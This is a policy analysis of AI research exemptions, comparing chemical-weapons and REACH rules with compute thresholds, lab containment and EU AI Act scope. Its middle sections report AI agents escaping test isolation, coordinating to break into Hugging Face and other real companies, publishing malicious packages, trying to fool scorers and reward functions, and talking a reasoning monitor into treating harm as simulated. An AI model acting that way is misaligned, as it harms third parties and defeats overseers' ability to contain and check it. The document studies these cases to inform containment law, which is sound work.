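A country must describe a new facility in detail at least 180 days before it opens. Each year the country reports what the facility made and what it expects the facility to make the next year. International inspectors visit and may install monitoring instruments. At the small-scale facility, they check that the declared amounts are correct and that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the other declared sites, they also check that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical.

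A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams has none of these reporting or inspection duties, unless it is working on protection against chemical weapons. Protective work is probably excepted because a secret weapons programme would be most likely to hide there. Even 100 grams is dangerous, since about ten milligrams of VX on the skin can kill. But the treaty's negotiators were mainly worried about arsenals, which were far larger. Russia alone declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

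A weight limit also requires knowing which substances to weigh. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022) from the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, records that countries amended the treaty's chemical lists for the first time in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Until then, the Schedule 1 limits did not apply to those substances. The convention covers such gaps with a purpose test, under which any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

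### Two kinds of research under REACH

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, was adopted in 2006 and defines scientific research and development as experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Companies that make or import less than a tonne of a substance a year don't have to register it anyway, so the definition matters most for dangerous substances. A laboratory doing scientific research may use substances that REACH would otherwise restrict or require special authorisation for. The definition also comes up in arguments about the EU AI Act's research exemption.

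A separate category, product and process orientated research and development, covers work closer to the market, such as trials in a pilot plant. It has no fixed tonnage limit. For five years, a company may use as much of a substance as the development work requires without registering it. The company must first notify the European Chemicals Agency and name any customers taking part. The agency can require that only trained staff handle the substance, that it does not reach the public, and that the company collects what is left over. It can also extend the exemption if the research programme justifies more time.

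Suppose a company invents a flame retardant and tests 200 kilograms a year in its laboratory, which counts as scientific research. The work becomes product-oriented research when the company puts 30 tonnes through a pilot plant and sends samples to three furniture makers. Once ordinary sales begin, the company has to register the substance. The first stage has a weight limit, but whether work falls within the second depends on its purpose, who receives the substance and how long the trials last.

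A weight limit works well for chemicals because ten tonnes of a poison can generally harm more people than ten grams, and the amount is easy to check. It also hinders research little, because a gram of nerve agent has the same chemistry as a tonne and a chemist can learn most of what she needs from the gram.

### Counting operations

The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model.

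The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

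California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

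A developer can estimate the compute for pre-training with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

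OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, according to the online guide *Scaling Laws*. Its training therefore took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 operations, which is about a thirtieth of the EU threshold.

Suppose the invented company's model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold but under California's. Reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts, would add to the total because the model has to produce many answers before the training program can reward the good ones.

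### Which models would the thresholds catch?

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less". It also cites Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

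This is a problem for California's SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a report before it deploys a new frontier model. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations does not count as a frontier model under the law, however capable it is. The withdrawn US export control on weights used the same threshold and would not have covered these models either. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, since "most" allows for a few larger models. One reply to the forum post suggests that Mythos and Fable were above the threshold, but this is a guess.

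Developers themselves have misjudged how fast their training runs would grow. Willison (2025) quotes a writer who said Anthropic had told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, though future models would be "much bigger". Nearly two years later, most new Claude models were still below 10^26.

The disclosure also showed how little outsiders can measure the compute behind a model. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. In the same forum reply, a commenter who had put one family of Claude models at about 3 × 10^26 operations lowered that estimate. Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks put leading models at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

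An inspector with access to a company's data centres could do better. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 25,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations. The inspector would still need records showing which operations went into which model. An operation is also a less standard unit than a kilogram, because chips can do more operations a second if they use less precise numbers, so she would need a rule about precision.

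### How quickly does a fixed number lose its meaning?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves in less than five months and falls tenfold in about 15 months. The table shows this decline for a model that would take 10^26 operations to train today.

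| When someone trains an equally able model | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with only slightly more computing power than training GPT-3 took. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. By early December 2026, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations at the time of signing would have taken only about 1.2 × 10^25, so the state's threshold would have had to fall almost to the EU's to cover models with the same ability.

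The sixfold rate is an estimate. If the true rate were threefold, a tenfold fall would take about 25 months instead of 15. The bottom rows of the table are also uncertain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and help substantially only in large ones. Someone training with a GPT-3-sized budget might therefore not get the full benefit of methods developed for runs hundreds of times larger. Even so, the threshold would be badly out of date after two years at either rate.

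One reason for using weight in chemistry is that a chemist can still work with a gram, but the same effect undermines that reason for compute. If a new training method works only at large scale, researchers can't fully test it on a small model. The hidden behaviours in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments were also most persistent in the largest models. A low limit on compute would therefore stop researchers from studying some of the behaviour they most need to understand.

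### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds generally use them to decide which companies should test their models and report to the government. They rely on those tests, rather than the threshold, to assess how dangerous a model is.

Compute suits this modest job because a company can estimate it from its training plan but often can't predict what the model will be able to do. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the state must consider when it reviews the definitions. If possible, they should let a developer find out before training whether the law covers it, be simple to apply, and be verifiable by outsiders. Compute does well on the first two criteria and could do well on the third if inspectors had access to records. A threshold also spares most universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs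 large enough to reach it. Kaplan stresses the importance of better algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A threshold that catches too many models does less damage than one that misses a dangerous model, provided that the requirements for models above it are mild. If a company that trained a harmless model with more than 10^25 operations only had to notify an authority and run a standard set of tests, complying would cost it little. Permanent outside audits would cost much more.

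Sacks objects to a federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25 and that he says Anthropic wrote. He says it will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in remarks quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts a milder effect in California, as cheaper computing brings more models over the threshold.

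Sacks is right that a fixed threshold can catch more and more ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But as algorithms improve, developers can also train dangerous models with less computing than the threshold. A regulator therefore can't use a single threshold for long both to catch a particular ability, such as breaking into widely used software, and to cover only the leading companies. To keep catching the ability, it has to keep lowering the threshold until it covers many small developers, but to cover only the leading companies, it may have to raise the threshold as their training runs grow.

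SB 53 (Counsel Stack's text) requires the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but these reviews help only if somebody acts on them. At a sixfold annual rate, even a number that the legislature updated every year could be six times too high by the next update. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that included state baseline standards for all AI companies. Such standards would depend less on setting the right number.

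A limit could also apply to the trained model instead of the effort that went into it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken a limit on loss in the same way, because any that lowered the loss would bring a model closer to the limit. But pre-training loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so it could not be the only measure.

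None of these numbers marks the end of research in the invented project. By the time the company first tests its model, it has used most of the training compute. The total barely changes when the staff begin using the model for ordinary work, when the 50 partners get access, or when the company publishes the weights. A chemical manufacturer has to make more of a substance to supply more customers, but an AI company can copy a finished model without training it again.

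Limiting the computing power that employees may use to run the model would come closer to a limit on production. It would restrict how much work the model could do during those six months, and compliance could be verified from the company's own records. But a single copy might be enough to break into a hospital's network. REACH's time limit and list of named customers, neither of which depends on quantity, would do more to keep the six months of use from becoming permanent.

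## Does keeping a model in the laboratory keep its risks there?

Most research exemptions are based on the assumption that work inside a controlled facility endangers few people outside it. For an AI model, that would be true only if the model could not act on outside systems, no one could steal its weights, and the software it wrote did not create new dangers outside the facility. Someone would also have to notice quickly when one of these protections failed.

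The assumption is also weak for AI because the laboratory version of a model can be more dangerous than the product. Developers often test models without the safeguards that customers' versions have, whereas biosafety levels require more protection for more dangerous germs.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It gave the tasks to agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a job on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. They got past both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

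Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also got into an account on another service and the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Later they took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

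METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check whether they had cheated, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check.

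OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which excluded the company's handling of earlier warnings. The main source on those warnings is OpenAI's own account. An internal team saw agents reach the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over some shared software. The responders took the software offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later, after another alert.

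By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. It has since tightened the isolation of its tests and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

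The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a market-entry test would never have applied to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases it found, and the company added a fourth in September. In each test, Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional organisation's network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was connected to the internet by mistake.

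| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | The company, whose user data it downloaded and some of whose records it deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour | The owners of 15 systems that ran it, including a security company whose database it then entered |
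| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised the target was real | One company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Third parties that Anthropic has not named |

The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach before its July announcement had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests the day it first saw signs of trouble. Before restarting them, it added software that blocks any attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

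In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test with some of the same features, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the harm, but it would not have changed how the model behaves whenever it has access to another one.

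### The British test, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they would have what a capable human attacker would have, including the ability to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, including an attempt to push malicious code into a real software project, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

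The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm, partly because the project's maintainer had refused the code. It acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

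Two other companies have confirmed similar cases. The AI Incident Database lists a Meta model that reportedly exploited a flaw in a real third-party service during a cybersecurity test in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. These accounts are too brief to establish the causes.

### What could a containment law require?

The known cases have three different causes, and a legal standard would help with some more than others.

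| Cause | Case | What a law could require | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| A connection left open by mistake | Anthropic | A check of every connection before each test | Finding every mistake in thousands of tests |
| Internet access allowed on purpose | UK AISI | A written justification, a list of permitted sites and live monitoring | Keeping the test realistic |
| A barrier that the model overcame | OpenAI | Several independent barriers, and a duty to stop at the first sign of a breach | Flaws that nobody yet knows about |

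Accidental connections between a test environment and outside networks are the easiest problem for a law to address, because an inspector can check for them without understanding the model. If developers choose to give a model outside access, a law could require them to justify it. A model that finds unknown flaws in its test environment is much harder to contain, because the environment can meet every written requirement and still fail.

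A legal duty to stop testing might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had discovered a serious breach by 5 July, six days before the break-in began. Under a rule like the halt-and-report duty in the US biology policy, it would have had to tell an authority and keep the tests suspended. OpenAI says some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

A lawmaker drafting a standard could start from existing rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules that the company has asked every outside tester of its less-guarded, unreleased models to follow. Tests should normally run without internet access, and testers should verify this before each one. Testers should first have the model try to escape the test environment under close human supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that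 each task has a solution. That check might have helped at OpenAI, where 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board had never been solved by any model.

The rules also call for live monitoring, which has its own weaknesses. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its own incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably did, but another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. UK AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

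### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Anthropic decided in April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to its model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using.

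More capable models also make theft easier. Anthropic warns that attackers might use its own models, or other companies' models, to attack its systems. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached credentials for other internal services. Anthropic says none of the models in its first three cases tried to copy itself out, but a thief could direct a model to do so.

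A containment standard suits a model's weights better than its actions. As with export control, the company can keep track of the copies, and an inspector can test security by hiring specialists to try to steal the weights. The standard should apply as soon as a model is worth stealing, which may be months before its release.

### Models at work inside the company

Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. By April, Anthropic's traditional methods of access control and monitoring could no longer keep up with its internal use of autonomous agents. The investigations of the summer's incidents also depended on models. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. METR used AI agents, which it described as "often-unreliable", for much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

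Outsiders cannot easily measure how much of the research is done by models, because developers keep much of the evidence secret, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

Using a model internally can create risks outside the laboratory even if the model never connects to an outside system. If an agent puts a security flaw into the company's software, customers receive the flaw with the next update. If agents help train the next model, they may pass their faults on to it.

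A company can also train a model to misbehave by accident. While OpenAI was training the prototype that later attacked Hugging Face, it sometimes rewarded the model for solving a task by tampering with its surroundings, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

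Both companies had been monitoring their internal coding agents more closely than their tests, so the summer's incidents do not show that everyday internal use is more dangerous than testing. But internal use is harder to contain. A developer can run a test on a sealed network, whereas an agent that maintains the company's software cannot do its job without access to that software.

### A laboratory escape in Beijing

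In spring 2004, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS, a dangerous lung disease. Chinese investigators traced the infections to virus that staff had taken from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one, believing they had inactivated it. One of them, a postgraduate student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The World Health Organization counted nine cases in all. The student fell ill on 25 March, but the authorities did not report the outbreak until 22 April.

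Anthropic's cases began with a similar mistake, when people trusted a barrier they had not properly checked. Discovery was slow there too, as the company did not find out until August that a model had broken into outside systems in January.

The main difference is that the nurse could infect other people without any further connection to the laboratory, while the agents in the 2026 incidents ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled. Those organisations could stop the agents by ending the test. Stolen weights would be more like the virus, since the company could not switch off the copies.

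A second difference is that a model, unlike a virus in a freezer, may look for a way out, which makes it harder to contain. OpenAI's agents did this when they could not solve their tasks. It is also much harder to estimate how often a model will find a flaw in a barrier than how often a laboratory's door seal will fail, especially when each new model is better at finding flaws than the last.

### Was the harm small enough to accept?

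The known harm was modest, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Such incidents can also be rare. Anthropic's first three cases involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate in the British test was about one in 12, which suggests that the set-up strongly affects the rate, although the models and tasks also differed.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the British result "entirely unsurprising" given that the institute had allowed internet access and switched off safeguards. Those conditions are a fair reason not to conclude too much from the result about ordinary use. But if the result was so predictable, it was reasonable to expect the testers to guard against it.

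The harm was small partly because outsiders were careful or the testers were lucky. In the British case, a maintainer refused the malicious code, and the institute admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several instances. The public software library's security system removed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but in most replays it continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls that incident a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators, adds that it might be the last such warning.

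A better argument against strict containment is that tests need to be realistic. If a test leaves out the tools a real attacker would have, a developer may underestimate what its model can do and release it with weak safeguards. Models may also behave differently when a test looks artificial. In Anthropic's simulated replay of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to real conditions.

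Realistic tests do not always need access to the open internet. Testers can supply the necessary tools in advance, copy selected websites onto a closed network, or get permission to attack a real company's spare systems. For the few tests that need live access, they can limit the sites a model may reach and have someone ready to stop it. These precautions take money and time, but without them an accident could harm people who never agreed to take part.

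The containment test is therefore a useful condition for lighter rules if someone checks whether the containment works, but it is a poor reason to exempt everything a company does before release. In the invented project, the company's first tests could qualify if it ran them on a sealed network, secured the weights, monitored the model live and had to report any breach. The six months of internal use could not qualify, because the model would be writing software that other people run and helping to build its successor.

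## Where do today's AI laws draw the line?

The EU wrote its AI Act as a product law, so most duties begin when a company supplies an AI product or puts it to use. The Act also exempts scientific research. Lawyers disagree about whether these tests of market entry and purpose cover a model that a company tests or uses internally and never sells. California's law avoids part of the problem by mentioning internal use, but it requires much less of developers.

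### The exclusions and their key words

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model combined with what it needs to be useful, such as a chat window or tools for running code. A company places a model or system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of business, even for free. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use or starts using the system itself in the EU.

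Five provisions of the EU AI Act matter most for research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out their wording as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Excludes systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built them and put them into service |
| Article 2(8) | Excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service |
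| Article 3(63) | Defines general-purpose AI models, but leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market |
| Recital 25 | Separates scientific research from product-oriented research, which is free only until the resulting product goes on the market or into service |
| Recital 97 | Starts the duties for general-purpose models when they reach the market, and explains when a model used in its developer's own system counts as having done so |

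Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but don't let them override an article.

Article 2(6) can exempt a model indefinitely, as long as people use it only for science. Article 2(8) exempts almost any kind of work, but only until the product reaches the market or goes into service.

Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Wernick and Meding (2025) explain in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For a system in one of the Act's high-risk categories, such as software for hiring or border control, the developer must draw up a testing plan or work within a programme that an authority supervises. The boundary can be unclear even in ordinary cases. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*,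 an article on medical AI, technical checks unrelated to a system's clinical purpose may still count as development.

### The case that testing lies outside the Act

On the narrower reading of the Act, a company has no duties for a general-purpose model until it offers the model to someone else. Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, supports this reading. It covers companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Article 3(63) goes further by excluding models still in research or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model.

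The exception for real-world testing does not clearly change this result. It seems to be written for a developer that decides to try its product on real people. OpenAI did not decide to test its agents on Hugging Face, the platform the agents broke into in July 2026. It is unclear how the exception applies when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be contained (MLex, 2026).

This reading follows the Act's wording closely and makes sense for most products, since a toy that never leaves the factory can't choke a child. But under it, the Act would never have applied to the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

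### The case that internal use counts

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways in which the Act could cover a system that a company uses only internally:

- The company starts using the system itself in the EU, which the definition of putting into service expressly includes.
- The company uses the system in its business, which might count as placing it on the market.
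- The company's staff in an EU office use the system, which could make the company a "deployer" under the Act.
- The company runs the system abroad, but its staff in the EU use what it produces.

The second route stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", as Pistillo acknowledges, but it has some official support. The European Commission's guidelines give a general-purpose model "used for internal processes" as an example of market placement.

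These routes mostly concern systems, but Recital 97 connects them to models. If a developer builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. A frontier model can't do much work for its developer until it is part of a system that gives it access to code, computers and other tools. By this reasoning, internal use would bring most frontier models under the Act.

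Pistillo adds that the narrower reading would have an odd result, because the Act could then cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

The last part of Recital 97 exempts a developer that uses its own model for "purely internal processes" if the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. This exemption is a problem for the broader reading but also supports it, because there would be no need to exempt harmless internal use if internal use never triggered any duties.

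*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also concludes that the Act may cover models that are never released. It connects the question to AI systems that build their own successors, which often happens through internal use.

But the broader reading has a geographical limit. Three of the four routes require use or staff in the EU, and the fourth requires that someone in the EU use the output. An American company could try to avoid all of them by keeping a new model away from its European offices.

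### Duties that reach back to training

If the Act already covers an advanced model, the developer must assess and reduce serious risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", the Commission told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, also covers development before a model reaches the market.

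A company that plans to sell a model therefore can't wait until the launch to consider its risks. But this holds only if the law eventually covers the model. During training, a company may not know whether it will ever release the model, and if it decides not to, the duties might never apply.

The distinction matters for the Hugging Face attack because two models took part. One was the unreleased prototype, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. If that release included Sol and the EU, Article 2(8), which covers only work done before a model reaches the market, would not protect OpenAI's testing of Sol. The Commission would have a harder case over the prototype, which did most of the damage.

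### What makes research scientific?

A company might argue instead that its internal model exists for scientific research and falls under Article 2(6). The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU chemicals law, for guidance. REACH distinguishes small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from work aimed at a product.

Pistillo takes two criteria from this, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI:

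| Work | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model organism (a deliberately flawed model) | Scientific | It usually takes place under controlled conditions and does not aim to improve a product |
| Training a small model to learn how its internal calculations work | Scientific | It is often of no immediate use in a product |
| Changing a training method to fix weaknesses in current systems | Product-oriented | It improves the company's models |
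| Getting more work out of the company's AI chips | Product-oriented | It makes developing or running products more efficient |

The comparison with REACH has limits. Scale is a doubtful criterion because some pure science projects are enormous. Pistillo gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. EU data protection law also describes scientific research more broadly than REACH does, including technological development and privately funded work.

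The purpose of research is also hard to establish. A researcher may develop a new training method out of curiosity, and a year later the company may build its next product on it. Ron Fouchier raised a similar problem when he described his bird flu research in different ways. AI companies have even more reason to do this, because investors want to hear about products.

The exclusion requires science to be a model's "sole" purpose. A frontier model that helps with experiments but also writes software and answers employees' questions can't qualify, even if some of the experiments are excellent science. Pistillo also reads the provision as requiring the company to have developed the model for science from the start. On that reading, a company could not train a commercial model, reserve it for its researchers and claim the exclusion.

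Article 2(6) is less clear about scientific tools built around a general-purpose model. It refers to systems "or" models, so the tool might be exempt even though the model inside it is not.

Model organisms fit the exclusion best. Suppose the invented company makes a copy of its model that inserts bugs when it sees a certain phrase, and only the safety team uses the copy. The copy's only purpose is scientific, and the conditions are controlled. If the company later connected the copy to its ordinary software tools to see what happened, the purpose would still be scientific, but the conditions might no longer be controlled. Article 2(6) does not mention controlled conditions, so they matter only if a court borrows that requirement from REACH.

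### The invented project on both readings

The two readings give the same answer for most of the invented project. They differ mainly over the six months of internal use.

| Step | Testing and internal use lie outside | Internal use counts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No duties unless the company later releases the model | No duties unless the company later releases the model or puts it to work |
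| Tests for dangerous abilities | Same as for training | Same as for training |
| Six months of internal use | No duties unless the company later releases the model | Duties apply if the use has a link to the EU and is not purely internal |
| Access for 50 partners | Duties apply if any partner is in the EU | Duties apply if any partner is in the EU |
| General release in the EU | Duties apply | Duties apply |

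The partners' access counts even if they pay nothing, because the Act covers free supply in the course of business.

On the broader reading, the answer for the six months depends on what employees do with the model. If they use it only to sort the company's own invoices, the use is probably purely internal. If the model writes software that customers run, it is helping to provide a product. Using it to develop the next model is harder to classify. The company will probably sell the next model, but a lawyer could argue that the old one was useful but not essential for building it.

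Six months is a realistic period. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. If the invented model broke into someone's systems in its third month of internal use, the regulator would have to wait, under the narrower reading, to see whether the company put the model on the market. If the company then cancelled the launch because of the accident, it might never owe any duties for that model. Cancelling would often be the right decision, but the company should still be accountable for a careless test.

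### The Commission's investigation

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* states that the rules include extra obligations for the most advanced models, covering risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks.

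The attack on Hugging Face took place about three weeks before the new powers began, so OpenAI might dispute the timing of any penalty as well as the Act's scope.

The Commission has not committed to either reading. In September it told MLex that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, "might" count as market placement and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty. He wants the EU to update the Act if the exclusion turns out to cover models that escape from tests.

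By then the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

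In November the Commission asked both companies for further information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January 2027. Its sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

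Lawyers object that both companies' incidents happened during testing, which Article 2(8) excludes. The objection is strong for a model that had not reached the market or gone into service, but weaker for one already on sale. The Commission could also argue that a company that sells advanced models must manage the risks of testing them. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is only testing.

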